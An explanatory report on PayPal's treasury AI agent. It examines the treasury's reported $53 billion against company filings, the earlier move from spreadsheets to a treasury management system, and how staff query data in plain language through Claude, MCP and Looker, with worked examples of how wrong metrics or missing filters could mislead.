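# PayPal's AI agent for treasury operations

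## PayPal's treasury and the $53 billion it manages

PayPal's treasury department uses an AI agent to answer its staff's questions about the company's cash, investments and currency risks. An employee types a question in ordinary language, and the agent looks up the answer in the treasury's data or builds a dashboard from it. The trade publication PYMNTS covered the tool on 16 November 2026 in *PayPal Tracks $53 Billion in Treasury Cash With an AI Agent* (2026), but Buchholz (2026) had already described it as operational on 1 July in *Inside PayPal’s treasury transformation*, a case study for Deutsche Bank's publication *flow*.

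A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and write computer code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, so it can also look things up and carry out tasks. PayPal's treasury conversational agent has a fairly narrow job. Buchholz mentions questions and dashboards but doesn't mention moving money. The whole department manages the $53 billion in the headline.

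### What a treasury department does

Most large companies have a treasury department, which makes sure the company can pay its bills on time, manages its bank accounts, borrows money, invests spare cash and limits losses from changes in interest rates and exchange rates. Its staff need to know where the company's money is now and where it will be needed next, while accountants record past transactions.

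PayPal's treasury does the usual work on a large scale. PayPal's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that the company borrowed $2.0 billion in May 2026 by issuing notes and had $12.7 billion of notes outstanding at the end of June. It also had bank credit lines of about $5.6 billion, from which it had drawn ¥90 billion (about $556 million). In the first six months of 2026, it spent roughly $3.0 billion buying back its own shares.

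PayPal's treasury is unusually close to the company's product because PayPal sells the movement of money itself, whereas a carmaker's treasury handles the money that comes in from selling cars. In its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), PayPal reported 439 million active accounts in about 200 markets and $1.79 trillion of payments during the year, or about $4.9 billion a day. Can Balcioglu, PayPal's group treasurer, told Buchholz that his team is "closer to the business" than most other treasury teams.

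When a shopper pays in one currency and the merchant wants another, someone has to set an exchange rate, and PayPal then has to obtain the second currency. Balcioglu's team supports pricing and trading in more than 160 currency pairs. Customers pay PayPal for conversion, so a badly priced pair costs the company revenue.

The currency team also hedges PayPal's own currency risks. A hedge is a derivative contract that gains value when the exchange rate moves against the company and loses value when the rate moves in its favour. PayPal states in the quarterly report that it holds no derivatives for trading or speculation, so the "trading" that Balcioglu describes is presumably the buying and selling of currency that customers' payments require.

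PayPal's users can ask for their money back at any time, and the money sits in separate legal entities that answer to separate regulators. A banking subsidiary in Luxembourg holds European customer balances and is supervised by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF. In the United States, the subsidiary PayPal, Inc. holds money-transmitter licences in the states that require them, according to PayPal risk disclosures reposted by TipRanks. The treasury cannot pool all this money, because regulated subsidiaries need cash of their own to satisfy their regulators. PayPal warns investors that "not all of our cash is available for general corporate purposes". Foreign subsidiaries held $6.9 billion of the company's own cash and investments at the end of June 2026, 51% of the total.

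### What makes up the $53 billion

Buchholz splits the sum into about $13.5 billion of corporate cash, which belongs to PayPal, and $39.5 billion of customer funds, which PayPal holds for its users and must be able to pay out to them. Deutsche Bank, which published the case study, also handles payments for PayPal, so the figures are worth checking against the company's own filings. The table uses the balance sheets for the end of 2025, the annual report's closing date, and for the following two quarters.

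| $ millions | 31 Dec 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 8,049 | 6,977 | 8,306 |
| Short-term investments | 2,373 | 2,365 | 2,950 |
| Long-term investments | 4,330 | 4,125 | 4,009 |
| PayPal's own money, total | 14,752 | 13,467 | 15,265 |
| Customer funds | 38,198 | 39,501 | 39,743 |
| Both together | 52,950 | 52,968 | 55,008 |

The split fits only the end of March. The balance sheet that PayPal (2026) filed for that date gives both of Buchholz's numbers when rounded, and PayPal (2026) reported the same $13.5 billion in cash, cash equivalents and investments in its first-quarter results release. That was the newest balance sheet available on 1 July, since PayPal did not sign its June report until 28 July. The mix was different at the end of 2025, for which PayPal's *4Q & FY 2025 Results* gave $14.8 billion of the company's own money and $38.2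 billion of customer funds.

The numbers are accurate, but "cash" is a loose description of them. Of the $13.5 billion in March, only about $7.0 billion was cash or cash equivalents, which are very short-term holdings almost as good as cash. The rest was investments, including what PayPal calls strategic investments, which are stakes in other companies, most of them private. A treasurer can't use shares in a start-up to meet withdrawals at short notice. Those stakes came to $1.9 billion in December and $1.7 billion in June, so the March figure without them would be somewhere near $11.7 billion.

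PayPal excludes the stakes when it describes its liquidity to investors. By that stricter definition, its June filing shows $13.53 billion at the end of the month. This rounds to the same $13.5 billion given in the case study, but only by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

At the end of June, customer funds consisted of $13.7 billion in cash and cash equivalents, $17.4 billion in debt securities, $0.1 billion in time deposits and $8.6 billion in "funds receivable". Funds receivable, which made up more than a fifth of the total, are payments still on their way to PayPal, such as a card purchase that the shopper's bank has approved but not yet paid.

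PayPal's own cash and cash equivalents and those it held for customers totaled $22.0 billion at the end of June, about 41% of the $53.3 billion the department managed under the stricter definition. The "treasury cash" in the PYMNTS headline is mostly bonds, other investments and money in transit.

### What PayPal may do with customer funds

PayPal may invest customer funds, within limits. It aims to preserve principal and to hold eligible liquid assets worth at least 100% of all customer balances. Regulators and commercial law where it operates determine which assets are eligible. At the end of June, the securities backing customer funds included $4.8 billion of US government and agency debt, $4.6 billion of commercial paper (short-term borrowing by companies), $4.5 billion of mortgage-backed and asset-backed securities, and $3.1 billion of corporate bonds.

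PayPal may also keep the earnings on customer funds. It pays customers no interest on the amounts it owes them, and it books the interest on certain assets underlying their balances as revenue. Excluding payments in transit, customer funds came to about $31.1 billion in June, so each percentage point of yield on the full amount would be worth about $311 million a year. That is an upper bound, because some of the money sits in bank deposits that bear no interest.

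PayPal generally may not spend customers' money on its own business, but there is an exception in Luxembourg. The CSSF has agreed that PayPal's management may designate up to 50% of the European customer balances in the Luxembourg bank to fund lending in Europe and the United Kingdom. By the end of June, management had approved $2.0 billion, which PayPal puts at about 26% of the relevant balances. This suggests a pool of roughly $7.7 billion and a limit of about $3.8 billion. Management approved another $500 million in July.

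The exception seems to show up on PayPal's balance sheet. At the end of June, PayPal owed $41,743 million in "funds payable and amounts due to customers" and held $39,743 million in customer funds. At the end of 2025, it owed $40,198 million and held $38,198 million. The gap on both dates is exactly $2,000 million, the same as the amount approved for lending. The most likely explanation is that PayPal moves designated balances out of customer funds and into its own assets, as cash or as loans to borrowers.

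This need not conflict with the 100% standard, because that standard covers customer balances, while the liability also includes payments on their way out. But it does make the division between $13.5 billion of "corporate" money and $39.5 billion of "customer" money less clear. PayPal still owes the designated money to its users, and it acknowledges that in exceptional circumstances it might have to use corporate liquidity to meet its obligations on European balances.

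### Cash position and currency exposure

Two quantities come up constantly in a treasury, and PayPal's staff can put questions about both to the agent.

A cash position is how much cash a company has, by account, entity and currency, at a given time. For example, an invented company might start the day with $40 million in its American entity's New York account, €25 million in its German entity's Frankfurt account and £10 million in its British entity's London account. At $1.10 per euro and $1.30 per pound, the total is $80.5 million. But if the British entity must pay out £12 million by noon, it is £2 million short, and somebody has to move money or borrow before then. The breakdown therefore matters more than the total, and PayPal has to produce it across roughly 1,000 accounts.

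A currency exposure is the amount a company stands to gain or lose when an exchange rate moves. Take another invented company, which reports its results in dollars. Its customers owe it €200 million, it owes its suppliers €120 million, and it has hedged €50 million with a contract that fixes the price at which it will sell those euros. The open exposure is what remains:

€200m − €120m − €50m = €30m

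At $1.10 per euro, €30 million is worth $33 million. If the euro falls by 5%, the company loses 5% of that, or $1.65 million. Without the hedge, it would lose 5% of $88 million, or $4.4 million. If it hedged all €80 million, it would lose nothing, but it would also gain nothing if the euro rose.

Even in this small example, "our euro exposure" could mean the €200 million that customers owe, the €80 million left after subtracting the company's own debts, or the €30 million left after hedging. A colleague would probably know which figure the treasurer meant, but software needs a definition of the term.

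PayPal generally receives more foreign currency than it pays out, so a stronger dollar hurts it. The company estimated that a 10% adverse move in all foreign currencies at the end of June 2026 would have cut its pre-tax income by about $436 million before hedges. The currency contracts then in place would have offset $367 million of that, leaving a loss of about $69 million. Quoting the $436 million figure without saying that it excludes hedges would therefore overstate the loss about sixfold.

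That estimate covers assets and debts already on the books. PayPal runs a separate hedging programme for revenue and expenses that it expects in foreign currencies, mostly with contracts of 12 months or less. These contracts would lose about $413 million if the dollar weakened by 10%, but the foreign revenue they protect would then be worth more in dollars.

The method of calculation can matter even more than the choice of quantity. PayPal also estimates how much value its cash equivalents and debt securities would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. Its old method gave a loss of about $171 million for the end of 2025. Early in 2026 the company refined the method, chiefly in how it treats securities whose interest rate floats with the market, and the estimated loss for the same portfolio on the same date fell to $11 million.

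Treasurers usually get these figures from a treasury management system (TMS), software that records bank balances, payments, investments and currency contracts. PayPal had one when Balcioglu became group treasurer in 2022, but his staff still did much of the work in Excel.

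## 2022 to 2025: from spreadsheets to one treasury system

Can Balcioglu had been at PayPal for twelve years when he became group treasurer in 2022, and he started by ordering a review of the department's systems. He told Buchholz the review found that core processes depended on Excel and mostly manual checks, and that the department used only 10 to 20% of the functions in its treasury management system (TMS).

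Over the next few years, PayPal's treasury moved the work from spreadsheets to the treasury management system (TMS). Several figures in coverage of the AI agent, such as the 90 retired spreadsheets, come from this earlier project.

### How the treasury came to depend on Excel

PayPal had already simplified its treasury once. According to Treasury Today's *PayPal, Highly Commended, Best Liquidity Management Solution* (2016), the department used to manage 18 separate pools of cash, hedge in the name of 25 entities and settle debts between subsidiaries across hundreds of bank accounts. PayPal centralised much of this in a new treasury company in Luxembourg. But its yearly payment volume grew more than sixfold, from $282 billion in 2015 to $1.79 trillion in 2025, and the treasury kept adding software.

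EuroFinance's *Getting the most out of treasury technology* covers a 2021 conference where Haomiao Zhang, then assistant treasurer, listed PayPal's treasury software. PayPal used Quantum, a treasury management system from FIS, for daily operations. It traded and processed currencies in FXall and Reval, ran its investment portfolio in another FIS product and kept its bank account records in a fifth system, eBAM. PayPal wasn't using eBAM's electronic link to the banks, so staff still had to handle paperwork.

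Balcioglu told Buchholz that each specialist tool was justified on its own, but that together they made reconciliation (checking that two records of the same thing agree) much more complex. Suppose a trader buys €50 million for $55 million on a trading platform. A second system stores the contract, and the TMS has to show the dollars leaving New York and the euros reaching Frankfurt two days later. If someone types the wrong date into the TMS, the dollar position will be wrong by $55 million and the euro position by €50 million until an employee notices that the records disagree.

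The number of pairs of systems that could disagree grows faster than the number of systems. Five systems form ten pairs, and eight form 28. Not every pair shares data, but a company can still avoid a lot of checking by choosing one reference system and comparing the others only with it. Five systems then need four comparisons.

PayPal hired two treasury technology specialists to sort this out, Mohammad Mirza from GE and Deepa Palamuttam from Intel. In EuroFinance's *Roadmaps to results*, Palamuttam recalls asking the engineers for a diagram of how all the treasury's systems fitted together, because nobody had a complete one. Staff had also set up bots, small programs that do repetitive tasks, for work the TMS could do itself. The vendor's demonstration of the software showed that ticking a box would make a bot unnecessary.

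Some treasurers quoted in treasuryXL's *Managing Corporate Treasury with Spreadsheets* argue that manual checks force people to know their data, whereas a TMS can become a black box. They also say that spreadsheets work best with few banks and modest amounts of data, which rules out a company with roughly 1,000 bank accounts. Like PayPal, many multinationals have stretched Excel too far, according to EuroFinance's *How two treasurers automated cash management* (2026).

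### The 2023 reorganisation in Europe

Two projects in 2023, both with November deadlines, changed how PayPal handled cash in Europe and show why it has so many accounts.

The first was a sale of "pay later" loans, which let shoppers take goods now and repay in instalments. PayPal (2023) announced in June that funds managed by the investment firm KKR would buy up to €40 billion of existing and future loans from five European countries. The funds committed €3 billion at a time, replenished as the deal went on. PayPal would still make the loans and deal with the borrowers.

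This complicated the treasury's work. When a shopper in Germany repaid an instalment, the money might belong to PayPal or to KKR's funds, depending on whether PayPal had sold that loan. PayPal therefore had to keep its lending cash separate from its other cash. Treasury Today's *Treasury innovation and strategic transformation pay off at PayPal* (2024) describes how J.P. Morgan set up client money accounts for the deal and blocked account agreements, which restrict who can withdraw money.

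PayPal's *Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2023*, the audited accounts of its Luxembourg bank, record sales of $2.7 billion of existing loans in the last quarter. They also list a $342 million liability called "Collections payables - Danube", which had been zero a year earlier. Danube looks like a code name for the sale. If so, the $342 million was probably money that PayPal had collected from borrowers and still owed to the buyer.

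The second project followed from Brexit. PayPal's Luxembourg bank had continued to serve British customers under a temporary permission, which PayPal told them would expire on 31 December 2023. After the bank did three trial runs to check that it had selected the right accounts, PayPal moved these customers to a new company, PayPal UK Ltd, on 1 November, along with $1.8 billion of balances and the matching cash. This sum is separate from the initial proceeds PayPal expected from the loan sale, which were also about $1.8 billion.

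The new company couldn't share the old one's bank accounts. PayPal explains to its British users that the law requires it to keep their money separate from its own. Treasury Today reports that J.P. Morgan set up another group of client money accounts for this purpose.

A few such requirements can produce a long list of accounts. For example, an entity that works in five currencies and has to keep its own money, its customers' money and a loan buyer's money separate would need 15 accounts at one bank. Splitting it into two such entities would raise the number to 30, and adding a backup bank for each would raise it to 60. The treasury has to enter every account in its records and include it in the daily cash position. If it works in Excel, someone has to add the rows.

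### What PayPal moved into the TMS

PayPal's treasury department began by standardising cash positioning in the TMS, because regional teams had each been doing it in their own way. Buchholz reports that this eliminated 90 spreadsheets and saved about 1,700 hours a year, or about four-fifths of the annual paid hours of one full-time employee on a 40-hour week.

That is fairly small for a department of this size. Sharyn Tan, who runs the team that manages cash for PayPal's products, told J.P. Morgan in 2024 that her team had around 20 people. The larger benefit is probably that staff no longer maintain 90 files in which a broken formula or an old version could distort the cash position. However, PayPal hasn't published error rates from before and after the change.

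Palamuttam gives a higher figure of about 3,500 hours a year, or somewhat under two full-time jobs. Her figure covers the wider effort, in which PayPal also merged two TMS platforms into one and trained users, all within two years. It presumably includes the 1,700 hours from cash positioning, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

PayPal also raised automated cash visibility from 78% to nearly 100% across about 1,000 accounts. If the percentage counts accounts, as the wording suggests, the treasury team could automatically see about 220 more accounts than before. Without an automatic feed, an employee typically has to log in to the bank's website or wait for a statement to check an account. Tan said that poor visibility into where cash is and how much is available is more common in treasury than people realise.

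The amount of money in those 220 accounts is unknown. They may have held 22% of the cash, but the share would be much lower if PayPal connected its biggest accounts first, as companies have good reason to do. Even a small account can still matter if a subsidiary has to make a payment from it that morning.

PayPal added data on customers' payments to its forecasts, and "cash positioning accuracy" rose above 99%, though this figure is harder to interpret than the previous one. The payments data help because much of tomorrow's cash depends on what customers and merchants do today. Palamuttam's team began with forecasts two weeks ahead and used machine learning to detect when merchants, or the acquirers that process card payments for them, were paying early or late.

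Buchholz gives no starting value for the accuracy and doesn't say how PayPal measures it. Suppose the treasury expects $60 million in one account and $40 million in another, and finds $55 million and $45 million. A measure based on totals would give 100%, even though the first account is $5 million short. PayPal held $22.0 billion in cash and cash equivalents in June 2026, including its customers' money, so an error of 1% of that would be $220 million.

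Moving the currency contracts was the riskiest part. PayPal had kept them in a separate system, perhaps Reval, and moved them to the TMS without pausing its trading. Buchholz says the team used a "disciplined proof-of-concept approach", which normally means testing the new setup on a small scale before relying on it.

The Luxembourg bank's accounts indicate what a pause could have cost. At the end of 2023, the bank held contracts in 21 currencies with a combined face value of about $5.1 billion, all maturing on 25 January 2024. The contracts it held a year earlier also all matured within four weeks. The bank evidently replaces its hedges often, so being unable to trade around a maturity date would leave it exposed to currency movements. Its largest position was a contract to sell £2.0 billion, worth $2.6 billion. Without that hedge, a 1% fall in the pound would have cost about $26 million.

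PayPal also rebuilt its bank account records into what it calls a "true system of record", the one list used to settle any disagreement about which accounts exist and what their details are. Reconciliation with that list is now automatic. eBAM was supposed to provide such a list. Zhang had already called it the treasury's "source of truth" in 2021, so buying the software evidently hadn't been enough.

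The last change concerned wires, which are individual bank transfers, often for large amounts. PayPal's treasury sends roughly 3,000 a month, while the company processes about two billion customer payments. About 80% of the wires now go through without manual steps, partly because PayPal removed duplicate checks. Staff still handle the other 600, or nearly 30 every working day. Some of these may be unusual payments that a person should review anyway. Buchholz doesn't give the earlier percentage, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

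All these results come from PayPal. The project helped the team win an Adam Smith Award for the best treasury solution in the Americas, but according to Treasury Today's *Showcasing excellence in treasury* (2026), contenders write their own entries and the judges look for quantifiable benefits, so companies have a reason to choose their most flattering numbers. The figures are still plausible, and some are so modest that it's hard to see why anyone would invent them.

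PayPal went from two treasury management systems to one, but Palamuttam said that eight or nine systems still supplied data to the treasury department, and she was planning to add a new currency tool. The department copies all their data into a data lake, a large common store, which it uses to build its dashboards. In 2025, the department ran a separate pilot that moved more than $1 billion between PayPal entities using the company's own stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

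### Why the agent needed this work first

These gains came from the infrastructure project, not the AI agent. Buchholz lists them as the project's results and turns to AI only "with the groundwork complete". PYMNTS also credits the reduction in spreadsheets, the hours saved and the improved visibility to PayPal's "broader treasury overhaul", but its headline is about the agent, so readers could mistakenly credit the agent with the gains. The cash forecasts use machine learning, a form of AI, to predict payment flows, but this is separate from the agent, which answers employees' questions.

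The order of the work made sense. Palamuttam said that when she joined PayPal, she had to fix what wasn't working before she could get to "the cooler terminologies of API and AI". (An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another.)

Missing accounts would have been the most obvious problem for an agent. If asked for PayPal's total cash in euros, an agent that could reach only 780 of 1,000 accounts would add up those balances and return a plausible total. An experienced analyst might remember that the Polish balances arrive by email on Tuesdays, but the agent would need that information in its data or instructions. Without it, nothing in the answer would show that balances were missing.

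Standardising the cash position calculation in the TMS settled any differences between regional teams' methods before anyone used the agent. PayPal could in principle have connected a language model to the 90 old spreadsheets instead, but if two teams had calculated their positions differently, the agent would have had to choose between the methods or mix them. Outdated copies and typing errors in the files could also have made its answers wrong.

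The currency contracts and account records matter for a similar reason. One of Buchholz's example questions for the agent is about exposure in a certain jurisdiction over a certain period. To answer it, software needs records of which entity owns each account and where that entity is based. It also needs the currency contracts, since these hedges offset most of PayPal's currency exposure. When the contracts were in a separate system, anyone who looked only at the TMS would have missed them.

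PayPal's treasury also moved its data to the cloud, as part of a shift that other departments were making. In her 2024 interview, Tan said it would be "super cool" to prompt a system for a forecast or a model based on "vast amounts" of economic and company data.

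## Up to spring 2026: how PayPal staff came to question company data in plain language

While the treasury was moving its data to the cloud, PayPal was also moving most of the data it uses for analysis into BigQuery, a Google database. It then gave about 5,000 employees a way to question that data in plain language. PayPal and Google have described this company-wide system in much more detail than the treasury's conversational agent. Google sells most of the software in the system, so its account is partly marketing, but it is specific enough to show how a typed question reaches the database and how the answer comes back.

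### Moving the data to BigQuery

BigQuery is a data warehouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data rather than for processing payments as they happen. PayPal started with about 400 petabytes (400 million gigabytes) in a dozen separate systems, according to PayPal executives Iyer and Walia (2026) in *PayPal's historically large data migration is the foundation for its gen AI*. Some of the systems came with acquisitions such as Venmo and Braintree, and others existed because PayPal had run into limits of scale. If a small business sold online through PayPal and took local payments through Venmo, PayPal found it slow and costly to see the whole business at once.

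According to The Stack, PayPal finished the first stage in May 2021, when it had moved half of its Teradata warehouse, the largest of the old systems. The pandemic had put the old systems under strain. Google Cloud's *Data Journeys* reports that PayPal's data grew 400% in two years, a fivefold increase if taken literally. Also that May, Google Cloud (2021) announced that PayPal was moving more of its core infrastructure to Google after a 24% jump in active accounts. PayPal could now add computing capacity in hours instead of months.

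Iyer and Walia present the migration mainly as preparation for generative AI. That can't have been the whole reason at the start, because the first stage finished about 18 months before ChatGPT came out. PayPal did already mention machine learning in 2021, but it also wanted one central platform where its staff could keep using SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It had considered expanding its own data centres but decided that would cost too much and take too long. Another reason was that BigQuery lets a company add storage or computing power without having to buy more of both.

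The Stack reports that PayPal moved all 400 petabytes, but Iyer and Walia write that the company moved "more than 300 petabytes". Their figure is more likely to be right, since they were in charge of the migration. They also report that PayPal shut down around 25% of its workloads (the regular jobs that run on the data) and removed duplicates between platforms, so it had less to move than it had stored. The Stack seems to have mistaken the amount stored for the amount moved.

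PayPal's queries now run 2.5 to 10 times faster, and the data for training its AI models is 16 times "fresher". The executives don't say how old the data used to be. Cutting its age from 16 days to one day would make little difference to a treasurer who has to fund a payment by noon, but cutting it from 16 hours to one hour would help a lot.

### Agreeing on what the numbers mean

Even when all the data is in one database, teams can interpret the words in a question differently. One team might count everyone who paid for something in the past month as "active", while another counts everyone who did so in the past year. Both could query the same table correctly and still get different numbers.

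PayPal handled this with Looker, Google's software for reports and dashboards. Looker has a semantic layer, a shared set of definitions that sets how the company calculates each business figure from the database. Analysts write the definitions in a language called LookML. They define measures, which are calculated quantities such as total revenue, and dimensions, which are attributes for grouping or filtering results, such as country or date. They also set up "explores", which are groups of related tables with instructions for joining them.

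Looker also made analysis faster. Google Cloud's *PayPal secures and scales governed conversational analytics with Looker, MCP* explains that analysts used to copy whole tables out of the database before they could start work. Looker instead writes a query and sends it to BigQuery, which does the calculation on the current data and returns only the result.

### From a typed question to an answer

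PayPal's employees type questions into Claude Desktop, the computer app for Anthropic's language model Claude. The app reaches Looker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to data and tools. An MCP server is a program that gives the model a list of tools and describes what each does and what information it needs.

PayPal built its server on Google's open-source version. It hasn't published a record of a question passing through the system, but *MCP Support For Looker With MCP Toolbox* shows one from the public version, in which a user asks for a pet shop's 2024 revenue by sales channel and product category. Google Cloud's example of a PayPal question is "What was the Total Payment Volume (TPV) for the UK market last quarter?" If PayPal's server works like the public one, the question goes through these steps:

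1. Claude calls a tool that lists the sets of definitions in Looker and picks one that looks relevant, perhaps the one for payments.
2. It lists the explores in that set and picks one.
3. It lists the measures and dimensions in the explore, and finds total payment volume, country and date.
4. It sends Looker a request for total payment volume, with the country set to the UK and the date set to last quarter.
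5. Looker turns the request into SQL, and BigQuery runs it.
6. Claude receives the result and writes the answer.

Claude fills in a kind of form here, so it doesn't have to write SQL. The form in Google's *looker-query* has eight fields. The set of definitions, the explore, and the list of measures and dimensions are required. Filters, pivots (which spread the results across columns), sorting, a row limit and a time zone are optional. Using a form prevents some common mistakes in AI-written SQL, such as guessing a column's name or joining two tables in a way that counts some payments twice.

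Claude can still fill in the form wrongly. "The UK market" could mean payments by British shoppers or payments to British merchants, and a Londoner's purchase from a shop in Berlin belongs only to the first group. If Looker has a dimension for each, Claude has to choose between them.

The last step can also go wrong, because Claude writes the reply itself. In the pet shop example, it listed eight revenue figures to the cent. If the user had then asked for the total, Claude might have added them up itself instead of querying Looker again, and Looker's definitions would not have prevented an arithmetic error.

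PayPal can use models other than Claude for this kind of work. In Google Cloud's *PayPal*, Srinivasan Manoharan, who directs the company's AI platform, says its developers can choose between Claude, Gemini and open-source models through "one consistent layer". Since payment volume is defined in Looker, changing the model wouldn't change how PayPal calculates it. But a new model might pick the right measure more or less often, so PayPal would need to test the system again.

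PayPal said in April 2026 that employees now get answers in minutes instead of hours. Vinod Ganesan, who runs its analytics platform, makes the more modest claim that answers come "more than 50%" faster. Going from two hours to ten minutes, for example, would shorten the wait by about 92%, so either the two claims cover different tasks or one of them is imprecise.

### Passwords and audit records

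Security was the harder part for PayPal. Looker has to identify each user, and the public MCP server supplies a client ID and a client secret for this, which work like a username and password for software. Google Cloud's *Use Looker with MCP, Gemini CLI and other Agents* tells users of Claude Desktop to enter both in a configuration file on their own computers. Anyone who copied that file could query the company's data without going through Claude. With 5,000 users, there would be 5,000 such files, which PayPal's security rules forbid.

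PayPal's engineers therefore wrapped the server in a program that handles the credentials automatically. An employee installs the tool from PayPal's internal software centre with one click. The program fetches the credentials from Looker and stores them in an encrypted vault. It also encrypts the access tokens, which the software presents to Looker to gain access, and keeps them in Redis, a fast data store. The employee never sees the credentials or the tokens.

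The server sits in what PayPal calls its MCP Hub, behind a proxy between the AI models and the company's systems. This gives PayPal one place to monitor the traffic and keep an audit log. Both companies say PayPal can audit the interactions, but neither has published what the log contains. Even a complete log would help trace a wrong number in a board presentation only after someone suspected an error, and an auditor would then want at least the employee's question, the measure and filters the model chose, the SQL and the result.

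Encryption also doesn't control which employees can see which data. A customer success manager, for example, has no obvious need to see the treasury's bank balances. Google Cloud is previewing an alternative, the *Looker-managed MCP server*, in which each user signs in with an ordinary Looker login, the AI agent gets only that person's permissions, and Looker logs every action. PayPal may well apply similar permissions in its own system, but the published description covers only the credentials.

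### How a missing filter can overstate cash by €180 million

A treasury example shows what the semantic layer adds. Suppose a European entity has €230 million in four bank accounts, of which €180 million is customer funds. The database holds these rows:

| account | entity | owner | balance (€ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Europe | customer | 120 |
| 2 | Europe | customer | 60 |
| 3 | Europe | corporate | 35 |
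| 4 | Europe | corporate | 15 |

A treasury employee asks, "How much cash does the European entity have available?" A language model that writes its own SQL might produce this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM bank_balances
WHERE entity = 'Europe';
```

The query adds up all four rows and returns 230. It runs without an error message, and each balance it adds is correct. But €180 million of the total is customers' money, which the entity can't spend on its own bills. If the treasurer relied on the answer and promised €100 million to another subsidiary, the entity would be €50 million short.

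The right query needs one more line:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM bank_balances
WHERE entity = 'Europe'
  AND owner = 'corporate';
```

This returns 50. A good model might well add the line, especially if the column has a clear name like "owner". But in a real database the column could have a name like "acct_cls_cd" and contain the values 1 to 7, and the model would have to identify which values stand for customer funds. It would also have to apply the filter every time, however the employee phrased the question.

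With a semantic layer, an analyst writes the filter once, as part of the definition. Google Cloud's *filters (for fields)* describes how to attach a filter to a measure, and by that method available cash would look like this:

```
measure: available_cash {
  type: sum
  sql: ${balance} ;;
  filters: [owner: "corporate"]
}
```

Now Claude only has to request "available_cash" for the European entity. Looker adds the corporate filter to the SQL, so everyone who uses that measure gets the same answer, €50 million.

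Some treasury figures are harder to define. An open currency exposure, for instance, needs separate measures for receivables, debts and hedges. Looker's filters don't work on a measure that combines other measures, so the analyst has to put the currency filter on each part separately. Suppose a company has an open euro exposure of €30 million, as well as €100 million of hedges in other currencies. If the analyst forgot the filter on the hedges, the measure would subtract those too and give an exposure of minus €70 million, and a treasurer who trusted that number would trade in the wrong direction.

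### What "near 100% accuracy" covers

In its summary, Google Cloud credits the system with "near 100% accuracy in AI-generated insights". Venkata Sangaraju, a PayPal engineer who worked on it, makes a narrower claim in the same text of "almost 100% accuracy against our defined metrics". His claim is easier to believe because, once Claude has requested the right measure with the right filters, Looker calculates it as it would for a dashboard, so the result should nearly always match the definition.

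Neither company has published the test behind the figure. It would help to know how many questions the test had, who wrote them, and whether they were clear requests for a named metric or the vague questions people ask at work.

The figure apparently leaves out questions that no metric covers. Suppose the European entity has €50 million of available cash, the regulator requires it to keep €20 million of that, and the treasurer asks how much it could send to the parent company. The answer is €30 million, but Looker can't calculate it if nobody has entered the requirement. The model should report that it has no such metric, but it might instead return the €50 million because available cash is the closest metric on the list.

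Questions without a matching metric could lower overall accuracy considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that employees ask 1,000 questions, of which 800 have a matching metric. If the system answers 99% of those and 60% of the others correctly, it gives 792 + 120 = 912 correct answers. PayPal could truthfully report 99% accuracy on questions that match its defined metrics, even though 88 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Researchers have published benchmarks of how well models write queries, but PayPal hasn't released equivalent results for its own staff's questions.

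The model could also choose the wrong metric. A treasury has good reason to define "total_balance" as well as "available_cash", because it needs to know how much money is in its accounts regardless of who owns it. If an employee asks how much cash the entity has, the model could pick either. If it picks "total_balance", it will again answer €230 million, but this time the figure will match a company definition. Whether that counts as an error in Sangaraju's "almost 100%" figure depends on how PayPal ran its test.

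The data can also be out of date. Looker queries BigQuery live, but BigQuery only has what other systems have loaded into it. If the last load was at midnight and the entity paid out €20 million at nine in the morning, the metric will still return €50 million at ten, when only €30 million is left. The definition and the query are both correct, so a test against defined metrics wouldn't catch the error.

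Finally, people can get the definitions wrong. If someone mislabels account 2 as corporate, available cash becomes €110 million in every answer and on every dashboard. A shared mistake can be harder to spot than an individual one, because colleagues' numbers will agree when they compare them. For PayPal's own books, an analyst who defines "available cash" has to decide whether to count the $2.0 billion of European customer balances that management has designated for lending.

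AI is also starting to write the definitions. In early pilots, PayPal's developers described a dashboard in plain language and the system generated the LookML and the chart code, which cut the work from hours to minutes. Looker makes users switch to a development mode before they or an AI agent can edit LookML, so they can test a change before it goes live. That step matters more when the same model writes a definition and later uses it to answer questions. Someone who knows what the measure should include needs to check the definition before the model uses it.

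### How similar products expose errors

Several companies now sell tools that let users see how an AI system arrived at a number. In *Conversational analytics in BigQuery brings trusted agentic reasoning to everyone* (Krishnan and Wu, 2026), Google describes a product that works inside BigQuery and became generally available on 30 June 2026. The product shows its reasoning steps and the exact SQL, and lists the tables, definitions and glossary terms behind each answer. It is also supposed to ask a question when a request is vague.

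Visible SQL would reveal the €230 million mistake to anyone who noticed the missing line about the owner. But PayPal built its system for people who don't write SQL, and many of them probably can't read it either. The list of sources could help them more. A note under the answer such as "total balance, all accounts, including customer funds" would warn a treasurer.

It would be better still for the agent to ask a clarifying question before it gives a wrong number. If a user asks about the entity's cash, the agent could ask whether to include customer funds. It won't ask, however, if the model misses the ambiguity and is confident in the wrong reading. Google's product also stores what a user means by a term so that it doesn't have to ask again. That saves time, but a treasurer may want "cash" to mean all balances when checking bank limits and only corporate money when planning a payment.

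Other products give technical staff more to check. AtScale's *C2026.7 Tools Reference* lists a tool that confirms every column before a query runs and another that retrieves the query that reached the database. dbt Labs separates questions with certified definitions from exploratory work, which uses "flexible SQL". If a tool showed employees that distinction, they would know when an answer was not based on an approved metric.

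The public version of the Looker server has some of these features too. One tool returns the SQL that Looker generated, and another returns a link to the query in Looker, where the user can see the original numbers rather than Claude's version of them. PayPal hasn't said whether its employees see the SQL or the link by default.

### Whether the treasury's agent uses this system

PayPal has not published whether the treasury conversational agent runs on the Looker and MCP system. Buchholz doesn't name BigQuery, Looker, Claude or MCP.

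The two tools could plausibly share a system, since both answer plain-language questions and build dashboards. Can Balcioglu told Buchholz that his department benefits from the company's investment in AI tools and its technical support, and the treasury would have little reason to solve the credentials problem again by itself. But the department has its own technology team and data lake, and it may have reasons to keep data on bank balances and hedges out of a tool with 5,000 users. It could also have borrowed only some parts, such as the MCP Hub.

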